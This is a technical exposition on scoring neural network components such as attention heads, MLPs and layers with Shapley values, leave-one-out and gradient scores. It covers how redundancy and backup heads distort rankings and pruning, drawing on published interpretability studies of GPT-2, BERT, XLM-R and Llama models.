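Suppose any one of n units is enough for the full performance of 1, so that v(S) = 1 for every nonempty coalition S. In any order, the first unit added contributes 1 and the others contribute nothing. Each unit comes first in 1/n of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/n. Its solo score is 1, and its leave-one-out score is 0 if n > 1. Lei You (2026), in *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems*, gives the case of two identical AI models, either of which reaches the full score alone, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/2.

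The dividends give the same answer less directly. With three units, each single unit has a dividend of 1, each pair has −1, and the triple has 1. Every unit belongs to two pairs and the triple, so

leave-one-out score = 1 − 2 + 1 = 0

Shapley value = 1 − 2/2 + 1/3 = 1/3

The midpoint rule would give 1/2 here, which is wrong because of the triple's dividend.

Suppose the network needs all n units, so v(N) = 1 and every smaller coalition is worth 0. Only the last unit restored adds any value, and each unit is last in 1/n of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/n. The only non-zero dividend is d(N) = 1. The Shapley value splits it equally among the n units, while leave-one-out gives all of it to each unit.

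| Score | Any one of n units is enough | The network needs all n |
|---|---|---|
| Solo, each unit | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value, each unit | 1/n | 1/n |
| Leave-one-out, each unit | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of leave-one-out scores | 0 | n |

The Shapley values are the same in both columns, which limits what we can learn from them about redundancy. Kar and colleagues note that in every game whose units are interchangeable, each unit receives v(N)/n. Each head also receives 1/10 in a network that needs any three of its ten heads. The solo and leave-one-out scores in that network are all zero, because one head alone does nothing and any nine are enough. A head's contribution appears only when it joins a coalition of intermediate size.

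A Shapley value of 1/n can also come from very different measurements. When any one of the n units is enough, each unit adds something only to the empty coalition, so its whole value is measured with every other unit ablated, in a network far from the trained one. When the network needs every unit, each unit's whole value comes from ablating it alone in the intact network.

In *Cooperative or Competitive?*, Qu, Yu and colleagues (2025) computed dividends for attention heads in four language models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They grouped the heads of each layer into eight players, giving 256 coalitions per layer. They ablated a group by spreading its attention almost evenly over the tokens, and measured performance by the log-odds of the right answer. A few coalitions had large positive dividends, most had dividends close to zero, and some had negative ones. They interpret a positive dividend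 as cooperation and a negative one as "implicit competition".

Interpreting negative dividends as interference and positive ones as cooperation is unreliable when heads duplicate each other. Two perfect substitutes have a dividend of −1, although neither interferes with the other. Three perfect substitutes have a triple dividend of +1, although they do not cooperate. The sign distinguishes complements from substitutes only for pairs, and even then a negative dividend may come from one head partly cancelling the other.

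Units can also overlap without being copies. *MinShap* (2026), a paper on choosing input variables for statistical models, gives an example with a chain of three variables. Each is the one before it plus random noise, and the outcome is the third variable plus noise. Knowing only the first variable explains 1 unit of the outcome's variance, knowing the second explains 2, and knowing the third explains 3. A set of variables explains as much as its latest member. The scores work out as follows:

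| Variable | Solo | Shapley value | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Second | 2 | 5/6 | 0 |
| Third | 3 | 11/6 | 1 |
| Sum | 6 | 3 | 1 |

The first two variables add nothing once the third is known, yet both have positive Shapley values because they come before it in some orders. *MinShap* also notes that a Shapley value of zero implies a leave-one-out score of zero. That holds for explained variance, which an extra variable never lowers, but it can fail in a network with heads that make the right answer less likely.

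### A main unit and its backups

A backup may do a job less well than the unit it replaces. Let a main unit P reach the full 10 points alone and a backup B reach 8, with no gain from having both, so that v(P) = 10, v(B) = 8 and v(PB) = 10. The dividends are 10 for P, 8 for B and −8 for the pair. Each unit takes half of the −8 in its Shapley value and all of it in its leave-one-out score:

| Score | P | B | Sum |
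|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Shapley value | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Leave-one-out | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If B is a dormant backup, P alone produces the output of the intact network and has a direct effect of 10. P's Shapley value is 6, because in half of the orders B is restored before P, and P then adds only 2.

Adding a duplicate of B as a second backup lowers P's Shapley value by more than a fifth, although P's work in the intact network and its solo and leave-one-out scores don't change. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) defines two units as duplicates if adding either one to any coalition has the same result as adding both. P adds 10 points if it returns before both backups, which happens in a third of the orders, and 2 points otherwise, so its Shapley value is (10 + 2 + 2)/3 = 4.67. Each backup adds 8 points if it returns first of the three and nothing otherwise, so its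 Shapley value is 2.67.

With k identical backups, P's Shapley value is 2 + 8/(k + 1) and each backup's is 8/(k + 1):

| Number of backups | P | Each backup | All backups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4.67 | 2.67 | 5.33 |
| 4 | 3.60 | 1.60 | 6.40 |
| 9 | 2.80 | 0.80 | 7.20 |

As backups are added, P's value falls toward its leave-one-out score of 2. P always stays 2 points above each backup, so the ranking within the group does not change. However, units outside the group can overtake P. For example, if a unit Q adds 5 points to every coalition it joins, its Shapley value is 5 by additivity, regardless of the backups. P ranks above Q when there is one backup and below Q when there are two.

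Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues derived the same effect for a model's input variables in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). With two variables A and B, the Shapley value of A is the average of what A adds alone and what it adds after B. Adding an exact copy of B changes the weights from 1/2 each to 1/3 and 2/3, because B or its copy comes before A in two thirds of the orders. B's credit changes too, and neither B's new value nor the combined value of B and its copy equals B's old value. In the game of P and B, B's value falls from 4 to 2.67, while B and its copy together get 5.33.

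Kumar and colleagues conclude that the apparent importance of A and B depends on whether the analyst counts the copy as a separate variable, although the model behaves the same on real data. In their example, a harmless variable happens to match a sensitive one perfectly, so two fairness audits of the same model would give different numbers if only one included the harmless variable. *What makes you unique?* (2021) gives matching formulas for variables that help to identify a person in a dataset, such as an email address and a phone number that nearly always go together. Duplicating a variable lowers its Shapley value unless the variable is constant, and neither copy's value falls to zero.

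One remedy is to treat the copies as a single player. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that a player can be a group whose members are always present or absent together. Grouping the two backups returns P's credit to 6 and gives the pair 4, but the analyst must know beforehand which units are copies.

Another remedy is to divide the dividends unequally. If the backups take all of every dividend that they share with P, then P receives 10 and the backups receive 0, however many there are. Averaging only over orders in which P returns before its backups gives the same result. Kumar and colleagues discuss a similar proposal by Frye and colleagues, who keep only the orders that put causes before their effects, so that a variable that merely follows from another gets no credit. Kumar and colleagues consider the dependence on prior knowledge a significant limitation. Direct effects in the intact network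 could provide that knowledge for a dormant backup, but not for two active heads, since there is no reason to put either one first.

### A unit that needs any one of several copies

Adding copies can reduce even their combined credit. Suppose a unit U has no substitute and works only together with at least one of k identical copies of another unit, so a coalition is worth 1 if it contains U and a copy, and 0 otherwise. The heads that copy the name in GPT-2 small depend in a similar way on earlier heads that steer their attention, although several heads share the steering.

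U adds 1 unless it returns before all the copies, which happens in 1/(k + 1) of the orders. Its Shapley value is therefore k/(k + 1). A copy adds 1 only if U is already in place and no other copy is, so the order must begin with U followed by that copy. This has probability 1/(k + 1) × 1/k, so each copy's Shapley value is 1/(k(k + 1)).

| Number of copies | U | Each copy | All copies together |
|---|---|---|---|
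| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.033 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.009 | 0.091 |

The copies' combined share is 1/(k + 1). This share shrinks as k grows because a copy is more likely to be in place already when U is restored, and U then receives the credit for completing the combination. The copies as a group are still as necessary as U, since performance is zero if either U or all the copies are missing.

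With two copies this is the glove game, a standard example in which one player has a left glove, two have right gloves, and only a matching pair is worth anything. *Cooperative networks and Hodge-Shapley value* (2022) counts the orders in which the players can join. The owner of the left glove adds nothing in two of the six orders and 1 in the other four, so that player's Shapley value is 2/3. Kar and colleagues print 1/3 for each of the other two players, which must be a slip, because the three values would then sum to 4/3 instead of 1. The correct value is 1/6. They also apply the prenucleolus, a rule that chooses the division that makes the most dissatisfied coalition as satisfied as possible, and it gives the owner of the left glove everything.

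### Cut-offs on the score

Small scores for copies matter when researchers use the scores to decide which units to keep. Suppose they keep every unit with a Shapley value of at least 0.05. With four copies, each copy scores exactly 0.05, so they keep all four and the pruned network has full performance. With five, each scores 0.033, so they remove all five and the pruned network has no performance, because U alone is worth nothing.

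Keeping a fixed number of top-ranked units can fail in the same way. With ten copies and an added unit M that contributes 0.05 to every coalition, U scores 0.909, M scores 0.05 and each copy scores 0.009. The two highest-ranked units, U and M, together reach 0.05, while U and any one copy would reach 1. *MinShap* states more generally that ranking input variables by Shapley value does not always recover the best subset.

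Removing one unit at a time and recomputing the scores after each removal helps, because the remaining copies gain credit as others are removed. Starting from ten copies with a cut-off of 0.05, the process stops when four are left. Each step requires a new set of Shapley values, which takes a lot of computation for a large network.

Leave-one-out scores fail sooner than Shapley values, because each of two copies scores zero when the other is present. In the game where any one of n units is enough, the same cut-off of 0.05 on the Shapley value keeps every unit up to n = 20 and discards all of them at n = 21. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* avoids this dilution by scoring a unit by its largest gain in any coalition instead of its average gain. Each copy of the partner that U needs then scores 1, however many copies there are, so no cut-off below 1 discards them. However, the scores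 no longer sum to v(N), and every spare copy stays in the network.

### When leave-one-out equals the Shapley value

In an additive game, each unit adds the same amount whichever coalition it joins. All dividends of two or more units are then zero, so the solo score, the leave-one-out score and the Shapley value of unit i all equal d({i}).

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky construct such a game from attention weights. They treat the weights as pipe capacities, compute the maximum flow through the resulting network, and take the tokens at one layer as the players. A coalition's performance is the total flow through its tokens. They compute the flow only once, on the whole network, so removing a token takes away its flow and leaves the other tokens' flows unchanged. Each token's Shapley value is therefore its flow.

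They also give a proof that leave-one-out scores are not Shapley values "except in the degenerate case". It separates the orders in which i comes last from all the others:

φ(i) = (1/n) × leave-one-out score of i + (1/n!) × the sum of i's gains over all orders in which i is not last

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky assume that i adds something to at least one coalition other than the largest. They infer that the sum over the other orders is not zero, and therefore that φ(i) differs from the leave-one-out score. They say the assumption almost always holds in practice.

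The conclusion is right for most games, but the proof has two gaps. First, the sum can be zero even if i is not idle, because gains from adding i to some smaller coalitions can cancel losses from adding it to others. Second, the two scores can be equal even if the sum is not zero. In an additive game, the other orders contribute (n − 1)/n of the leave-one-out score, which brings the total to the full leave-one-out score. The paper's attention-flow game satisfies the assumption, yet the two scores agree there. The claim also has to compare scores computed from the same v, because any list of numbers is the list of Shapley values of some additive game.

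Dividends give the exact condition. The two scores of unit i are equal when

the sum of d(T) × (1 − 1/|T|) over every T that contains i = 0

Additive games meet this condition because every term is zero. Other games can meet it when nonzero terms cancel. For example, three interchangeable units might be worth 2 alone, 2 in any pair and 3 all together. Each pair then has a dividend of −2, and the triple has a dividend of 3. Each unit's leave-one-out score (3 − 2) and Shapley value (3/3) are both 1, although its solo score is 2.

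If a unit's gain never rises as the coalition grows, as with a pure substitute, its leave-one-out score is the smallest of the gains that the Shapley value averages. The two are then equal only if the gain is always the same. If the gain never falls as the coalition grows, the leave-one-out score is the largest of those gains. An attention head may duplicate some heads and depend on others, so its leave-one-out score can be higher or lower than its Shapley value. A quick test for a whole network is to add up the leave-one-out scores. If the total differs from v(N), at least one score differs from that unit's Shapley value. A matching total doesn't show that every score equals the unit's Shapley value, because overlaps and dependencies can offset each other in the sum.

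## How component rankings differ in practice

Researchers usually use Spearman's rank correlation to measure how closely two rankings of a network's units agree. It is 1 when two scores put the units in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when one order reverses the other. Most published comparisons leave out the Shapley value. They compare scores from the two ends of the range that it averages over, or single ablations with an approximation that takes little compute.

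### Noising and denoising

Activation patching, the standard way to score attention heads, uses two prompts. The model can answer the clean prompt, while the corrupted prompt changes or removes the information the answer depends on. Noising runs the model on the clean prompt but swaps in one head's output from the corrupted prompt, and the head's score is the loss in performance. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt but swaps in one head's clean output, and the head's score is the gain. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) computed both scores for every attention head in models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families.

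Noising is the leave-one-out score under resample ablation, since it disturbs only one head. Denoising resembles the solo score, but it runs the whole network on the corrupted prompt, whereas a solo score ablates all the other heads while the embeddings and MLPs still process the clean prompt. Denoising also restores the head's clean output, which the head could have computed only with help from earlier heads, so the true solo score of a name mover in GPT-2 small would probably be much lower than its denoising score.

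The two scores do fit exactly into a smaller game with two players, one head and everything else in the network, including the input. Denoising is the head's solo score in that game and noising is its leave-one-out score. The difference between them is the pair's dividend, which Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the interaction:

interaction = noising score − denoising score

By the midpoint rule, the head's Shapley value in this two-player game is the average of its two scores. The other player, "everything else", is different for each head, so each average comes from a separate game. The averages therefore do not sum to the network's performance and are not the Shapley values of a game among all 144 heads.

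How well the two rankings agreed depended strongly on the task and the model:

| Task and corrupted prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, one word switched between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Mary and John, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Completing a span of years with a later year, start year changed to 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
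| Mary and John, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Mary and John, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Completing a span of years | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

Vaidvanathan and colleagues explain the pattern with an upper bound on the interaction, the product of three quantities: how far the head's output moves between the two prompts, how far everything else moves, and how sharply the later computation curves. If the prompts differ by one word, the first two quantities are small and the rankings nearly coincide. If later layers only add up the effects they receive, the third quantity is zero, and so is the interaction, however different the prompts are, as in an additive game.

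Some benchmark networks come close to this additive case. Tracr compiles a hand-written program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know in advance how the network works. In 99 of 129 Tracr networks, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and pair of inputs. A ranking method could therefore do well on many of these networks and still fail on a trained model with backups.

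Close agreement between the two rankings does not show that either is right. When the corrupted prompt swaps the names, noising ranks all four heads that detect repeated sequences outside the top 26 in GPT-2 small. One of them, head 5.5, ranks second when the corrupted prompt instead has three unrelated names. The swapped prompt still repeats a name, so it barely disturbs the heads that detect the repetition.

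### Name movers and backups in the two rankings

GPT-2 small can be examined more closely because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what its heads do on the Mary-and-John sentences. Vaidvanathan and colleagues scored all 144 heads on 1,000 prompt pairs, with three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt. The table shows ten heads, with scores in points of logit difference and ranks in parentheses. The last column is the average of the two scores.

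| Head | Role | Denoising | Noising | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) | 1.43 |
| 9.6 | name mover | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | 0.31 |
| 10.0 | name mover | 0.82 (3) | 0.38 (10) | 0.60 |
| 10.10 | backup | 0.48 (4) | 0.11 (20) | 0.30 |
| 10.6 | backup | 0.31 (5) | 0.18 (15) | 0.24 |
| 10.1 | backup | 0.26 (6) | 0.11 (21) | 0.18 |
| 9.0 | backup | 0.08 (12) | −0.02 (128) | 0.03 |
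| 8.6 | steers attention away from "John" | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) | 0.60 |
| 5.5 | detects the repeated name | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) | 0.55 |
| 4.11 | marks each token with the one before it | 0.00 (62) | 0.45 (7) | 0.23 |

The four backups in the table are the ones that behave most like name movers. They rank between 4th and 12th under denoising but between 15th and 128th under noising, because their interaction with the rest of the network is negative. The name movers also rank lower under noising. Head 9.6, which copies the right name, ranks second under denoising but third from last under noising, because ablating it raises the logit difference by 0.47. Part of this increase may occur because head 10.7's copy suppression weakens when a name mover is missing.

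Denoising has the opposite problem. Heads 5.5 and 4.11 help detect that "John" occurs twice, but the corrupted prompt has no repeated name to detect. Wang and colleagues' circuit has nine heads that detect or mark the repetition. All nine rank in the top 26 under noising, but only head 5.5 does under denoising.

Averaging the two scores gives credit to both kinds of head. Among the circuit's 26 heads, the six with the highest averages are two name movers (9.9 and 10.0), three heads that steer the name movers' attention, and head 5.5. The Shapley value likewise gives some credit both to units that matter only when the network is nearly intact and to units that matter only when much of it is missing, whereas a score from one end of that range would miss one of the two. The average doesn't distinguish between the two kinds, however. Head 10.10, a backup, and head 7.3, which steers attention,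 have similar averages (0.30 and 0.32).

A negative interaction does not prove that a head is a backup for the name movers. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested this by ablating all three name movers and noising the other heads again. The scores of heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 changed by at most 0.02. The score of head 10.2, whose interaction with the rest of the network was only −0.07, rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 11.2's score rose from −0.36 to +0.24, so the head hurt performance when the name movers were present and helped when they were ablated.

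The three heads whose scores did not change could still be backups. The repeat measurement removed the name movers but left seven other backups in place, and when eight heads share a job, each can have a small leave-one-out score because the remaining seven can still do it.

The same experiment makes it possible to compute an exact Shapley value, though for groups of heads instead of single heads. Ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68 points. Ablating only the 26 heads of the circuit lowered it by 4.75, and ablating only the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. The circuit alone is therefore worth 3.68 − 1.44 = 2.24, and the other heads alone are worth about −1.08, because without the circuit they push toward the wrong name. Treating the two groups as players gives:

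| Group | Solo | Shapley value | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circuit heads | 2.24 | 3.50 | 4.75 |
| 118 other heads | −1.08 | 0.18 | 1.44 |
| Sum | 1.16 | 3.68 | 6.19 |

The 118 other heads help by one score and do harm by another. These effects nearly cancel, so the heads' Shapley value is close to zero. The name movers and their backups are in the same group, so the table doesn't show how the Shapley value would divide credit between them.

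### Gradient rankings and single ablations

Components can also be scored without ablation, using gradients. A component's gradient measures how strongly the model's error would respond to a tiny change in that component's weights. This method takes less computation than ablation because one backward pass through the network yields the gradients of all components. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, tested whether components with large gradients are also the ones whose ablation does the most damage.

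Ye trained small transformers from scratch to reverse or sort lists of integers. Each had four layers, with 16 heads and 4 MLPs in total. The training lists had 3 to 7 numbers and the test lists had 8 to 11, so the scores reflect performance on longer lists than the model saw in training. A list counted as correct only if every number was right. The ablation score was the drop in accuracy after replacing a component's output with its average. Ye repeated the experiment from ten random starting points for sorting and nine for reversal.

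The average rank correlation between gradient and ablation scores was 0.72 for reversal and 0.27 for sorting. These averages show weaker agreement, not inversion, although the paper's subtitle says that redundancy "inverts" attribution. Only 1 of the 19 models had a negative correlation (−0.18). A preliminary activation-patching check gave a correlation of −0.445, but for a single model.

Ye called components Gradient Bloats if they ranked at least 6 places out of 20 higher by gradient than by ablation, and Hidden Heroes if they ranked at least 6 places lower. Among the attention heads in the ten sorting models, 21 of the 35 Bloats were in the second layer and 17 of the 31 Heroes were in the last.

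Single ablations suggest that removing Bloats should do little harm, which held for reversal but not for sorting. For reversal, ablating the top two Heroes lowered accuracy by 36.4 points on average, compared with 10.1 for the top two Bloats. For sorting, ablating two Heroes lowered accuracy by 13.9 points and ablating two Bloats lowered it by 25.4, though the drop varied widely between models. In a further test, ablating sorting Bloats one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 points each, while ablating the same Bloats together lowered it by 43.8.

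Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that the single ablations predict. Ye gets that figure by dividing the joint damage by the average single damage, but for independent components the prediction would be the sum of the single damages. The sorting models had 3.5 Bloat heads each on average, so the sum would be about 11 points and the joint damage about four times as large. The ratio would be somewhat lower if any MLPs were also Bloats. Joint damage ranged from 10 to 73 points across models. In one model, the single damages averaged 9 points and the joint damage was 14, which is less than the sum, so the Bloats there were not substitutes.

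Even at four times the sum, the result shows that the Bloats that gradients ranked highly mattered a great deal as a group. Part of the disagreement between the two rankings is therefore an error in the ablation ranking, which undervalues substitutes. Ye instead treats the single ablation as the true importance and the gradient as the faulty estimate. Shapley values would have divided the joint damage among the Bloats, but Ye did not compute them.

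### Published Shapley rankings of heads and layers

Studies that compute Shapley values for heads or layers have mostly used them to decide what to remove. Held and Yang scored the 144 heads of XLM-R, a multilingual model that they had fine-tuned only on English data. They then tested it in 15 languages on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each language, they removed every head whose Shapley value was negative with high confidence, which came to between 4 and 9 heads. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.59 points, with gains ranging from 0.37 points in Swahili to 3.78 in Chinese.

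On a second task, labeling words by part of speech, 6 of 13 languages improved. Removing 18 heads raised the score for Chinese from 50.2% to 62.6%. In the other seven languages, no head was reliably harmful, so scores stayed the same.

Held and Yang compared their method with random removal and with an earlier gradient score by Michel and colleagues. Removing the same number of heads at random mostly lowered accuracy on the sentence task, while removing those with the smallest gradients left it roughly unchanged. The size of a gradient does not distinguish helpful heads from harmful ones, since removing either changes the model's error.

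To test the whole ranking, they also removed heads one after another, starting with the lowest score. Averaged over all stages of removal, accuracy was 5.8 points higher than with random removal and 0.6 points higher than with gradients. The Shapley ranking's largest lead over gradients was 12.2 points, with 44% of the heads left. Once more than 80% of the heads were gone, gradients did better, though neither method was much above chance. The Shapley values took about 100 times as much computation as the gradients, which is a lot for an average lead of 0.6 points.

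The comparison lacks a leave-one-out baseline, so it can't show whether the gains came from averaging over many coalitions or merely from using a score that can be negative. Leave-one-out scores can also be negative, so they can identify harmful heads with little computation.

Fekete and Bjerva scored the heads of BERT and RoBERTa by Shapley value on 67 grammatical constructions and grouped constructions with similar scores into ten clusters. For each construction, they masked the ten heads with the highest Shapley values and measured the loss of accuracy on every other construction. If those heads handle a particular kind of grammar, the loss should be greater within the construction's cluster than outside it. In BERT, it was clearly greater for three of the six clusters that also appeared in RoBERTa. This is evidence that the top ten heads matter as a set, but they did not test whether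 another ranking would have picked a better ten.

Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024), in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, applied Shapley values to whole layers. The players were the attention and MLP layers of Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, and the attention and expert layers of Mixtral 8x7B. Across six question-answering datasets, the three highest-scoring layers held 29% of the total credit in Llama 3 8B and about 37% in the two larger models. Most of these layers were at the start of the network, and the first attention layer was among them in all three models.

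Zhang and colleagues also ablated the layers one at a time. Removing one of the top-scoring layers often reduced the model to guessing, while removing any other layer usually had little effect. The Shapley and leave-one-out scores therefore agree about the most important layers. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Shapley estimator never removed more than four layers at once and so only tested networks close to the intact one, as leave-one-out does.

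None of these studies compares full Shapley values with leave-one-out scores for heads with known backups, which would be the most direct test. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* comes closest, with a table of all 1,024 coalitions of ten GPT-2 small heads.

### What truncated sampling does to redundant units

The published Shapley values for heads and layers are estimates from sampled removal orders that stop early. Held and Yang set their cut-off at half of the heads to favor the effects that heads have while most of the network is present. The idea of stopping early comes from *Neuron Shapley*, where the stopping point depends on the network's total performance. The usual justification is that a network missing most of its parts performs at chance, so removing one more part changes nothing.

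Redundancy undermines that justification. If either of two heads can do a job, a random half of the network contains at least one of them about three times in four, so the network can usually still do the job when sampling stops. Performance drops when the last substitute is removed, which often happens in the part of the order that the estimator skips.

Suppose that any one of k heads is enough for a job worth 1 and that the network has many other heads. A head gets credit in an order only if it is the last of the k to go. The estimator records the loss only if all k go in the first half, which has a probability of about (1/2)^k. Each head is equally likely to be last, so if skipped terms count as zero, its estimated value is

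(1/2)^k / k

instead of 1/k. For a pair of substitutes this is 1/8 instead of 1/2.

For complements, the loss occurs when the first member of the pair is removed. The probability that at least one member is removed in the first half is 3/4, and each is equally likely to be removed first, so each has an estimated value of 3/8. This is three times the estimate for a substitute, although the exact Shapley value is 1/2 in both cases.

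An estimator could instead leave the skipped terms out, averaging each head's losses only over the orders in which the head went before the cut-off. Each head does so in half of the orders, so every estimate doubles:

| A unit that belongs to | Exact Shapley value | Skipped terms count as zero | Skipped terms left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| no group (worth 1 by itself) | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| a pair of substitutes | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
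| a group of four substitutes | 1/4 | 1/64 | 1/32 |
| a pair of complements | 1/2 | 3/8 | 3/4 |

The choice doesn't affect the ranking, because it multiplies every estimate by the same factor. Held and Yang do not state which option they use. Zhang and colleagues leave out the skipped terms and acknowledge that this overestimates the Shapley values. They say the relative order "remains accurate", but the table shows that it can change. Two substitutes for a job worth 1 each have an exact value of 1/2, so both should rank above an independent unit worth 0.3. With the skipped terms left out, the substitutes score 1/4 each and rank below the independent unit.

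The distortion grows quickly with the size of the group. If any one of GPT-2 small's 3 name movers and 8 documented backups were enough, each of these 11 heads would have a Shapley value of 1/11. If each removal order stopped after half of the model's 144 heads, all 11 would be removed in only about 1 order in 3,000, so an estimate from a few hundred orders would probably give all of them zero. The real heads are not perfect substitutes, so the true distortion would be smaller.

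Truncated scores also need not sum to the network's performance. If skipped terms count as zero, the scores sum to v(N) minus the average value of the networks at which sampling stopped, so they sum to v(N) only if that average is zero. Held and Yang criticize the gradient score for not summing to the model's total performance, but their own estimates need not do so either.

Zhang and colleagues use a narrower sample, removing at most four consecutive layers at a time, reasoning that neighboring layers interact more strongly than distant ones. For the 64 players of Llama 3 8B, their formula gives 248 samples. Two distant layers that can replace each other are never removed together, so each looks dispensable, as it does under leave-one-out. The limit of four could matter even for nearby layers. GPT-2 small's name movers and backups lie in layers 9, 10 and 11, and a consecutive run that covers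 those three attention layers also includes the two MLP layers between them, which makes five players, one over the limit.

Another shortcut in Held and Yang's method is to stop sampling a head once the estimate is precise enough to show whether the head's value is positive or negative. This suits a search for harmful heads, but it leaves the order of clearly helpful heads uncertain, because the margin of error at that point may be nearly as large as the estimate.

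Truncation can help someone who wants to remove ten heads from a model. They have little need to know how the model behaves with only five heads left, and a score based on mild damage may predict the result better. But such a score is a weighted average over only the larger coalitions, and it divides credit among substitutes and complements differently from the Shapley value.

### Scoring again after each removal

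Re-scoring after each removal keeps pruning by Shapley values from discarding every copy of a unit. It is also a practical way to handle redundancy when pruning by leave-one-out scores. After one of two perfect substitutes is removed, the other's leave-one-out score rises from zero to the full value of the job they both do.

Measurements by Vaidvanathan and colleagues, who did not prune the network, show how much scores can change in a second round. After the name movers in GPT-2 small are ablated, head 10.2's leave-one-out score is six times its original value. The score of head 10.7, which originally worked most strongly against the right answer, changes from −1.25 to +0.27. Removing head 10.7 because of its original score would lower performance if the name movers were already gone.

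Ablating one component can lower another's score as well as raise it. Head 8.6 uses the information that head 5.5 supplies, so ablating head 8.6 lowers the leave-one-out score of head 5.5 from 1.08 to about 0.58. Re-scoring after an ablation therefore also identifies components that have become less important, which a single list would keep at their original rank.

The same approach works for MLPs. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ablated the early MLPs of GPT-2 small singly and in pairs on the task of completing a span of years. Ablating MLP 1 alone lowered performance by 0.374 points, MLP 2 alone by 0.517, and both together by 1.107. With MLP 1 already ablated, ablating MLP 2 lowers performance by another 1.107 − 0.374 = 0.733 points, about 40% more than ablating it alone.

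Re-scoring the remaining heads with leave-one-out after each removal is feasible. In a network of 144 heads, removing ten takes 144 + 143 + … + 135 = 1,395 evaluations, and removing them all takes 10,440. With Shapley values estimated from 1,000 orders, the first ten removals alone would take about 1.4 million evaluations. Held and Yang call their test of successive removals "iterative pruning", but they compute the scores once and then remove components in ranked order, so the test does not show how well Shapley values would perform with re-scoring.

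The order in which units are removed from the network is a poor measure of their importance. If two identical heads both score zero, measurement noise determines which is removed first. That head ranks near the bottom, and its twin may rank near the top. Re-scoring can also miss a group of units that is worth removing only as a whole, because it scores units one at a time.

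## Whether shared credit reveals redundancy or hides it

A dormant backup and a head that does nothing can both have a leave-one-out score of zero. The Shapley value distinguishes them because it is normally positive for the backup and zero for the idle head. But a positive value doesn't show that a component has a substitute, because a component that the network can't do without may get exactly the same value.

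### The argument that it reveals redundancy

A backup improves performance in coalitions that lack the unit it backs up. If it never lowers performance in the others, its Shapley value, which averages its gains across coalitions, must be positive. An irrelevant unit adds nothing to any coalition, so it is a null player and its Shapley value is zero.

The network that Gong and colleagues constructed for their proof about intact-network scores is an example. If its primary units are treated as one player P and the full answer counts as 1 point, then P alone is worth 1, the backup b alone is worth 1, and the two together are still worth 1. The irrelevant unit n adds nothing to any combination of players. All three have a leave-one-out score of zero, but their Shapley values are 1/2 for P, 1/2 for b and 0 for n.

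Comparing a unit's leave-one-out score with its Shapley value also gives evidence about how the unit relates to the others. Pairs of perfect substitutes and pairs of complements get the same Shapley values, but the leave-one-out scores are lower than those values for substitutes and higher for complements. A leave-one-out score below the Shapley value means that the unit adds less to the intact network than it does on average, as happens when other units can perform its function.

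The premise that a backup never does harm can fail. Suppose P is worth 10 points alone, B is worth 4 alone, and the pair is worth 6 because B interferes with P. B adds 4 points if it returns first and subtracts 4 if it returns second, so its Shapley value is zero even though it is a partial backup. Head 11.2 in GPT-2 small may be like this, since Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that it hurts performance when the name movers are in place and helps when they are not. Comparing Shapley values with leave-one-out scores still distinguishes B from an irrelevant unit, because B's leave-one-out score is −4 and an irrelevant unit's would be zero.

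Opposing units can produce the same gap between Shapley value and leave-one-out score as substitutes do. In Rushing and Nanda's example of partial cancellation, with x = 10, P is worth 10 alone, N is worth 0 alone, and the pair is worth 3. P has a Shapley value of 6.5 and a leave-one-out score of 3, as if it had a partial substitute, though N can't do P's job. In this small game, N's negative scores (a Shapley value of −3.5 and a leave-one-out score of −7) show that it opposes P. In a real network, many units might each oppose P a little, and their negative scores could be too small to distinguish from noise.

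A more serious objection is that a backup could have a tiny Shapley value even if it takes over smoothly when only the heads it backs up fail. Take a head in GPT-2 small that adds something only when all three name movers are missing. It earns credit only in the quarter of orders that restore it before all three, and in those orders an average of just 28 of the other 143 heads are already in place. Most of the heads that detect the repeated name would usually be missing, so the backup would have little information about which name to copy. A tiny value is still above zero, which in principle separates the backup from irrelevant units, but an estimate from a few hundred sampled orders might not detect the difference.

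### The argument that it hides redundancy

For pruning, a unit is redundant if the network performs as well without it. This is true of every unit when any one of n is enough, and of none when the network needs all n. The Shapley value of each unit is 1/n in both cases, so it can't be used to determine whether a unit is safe to delete.

Lei You extended the smallest case to a formal result about whole AI models. The method compares a model's responses with the best weighted mixture of its peers' responses, using non-negative weights that add up to 1. The part the mixture can't reproduce is the "peer-inexpressible residual", and its average size is the model's uniqueness. If two models respond identically to every input, and either one alone achieves the full score of 1, each has a Shapley value of 1/2 and a uniqueness of zero. A positive Shapley value is therefore not evidence that a model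 is irreplaceable.

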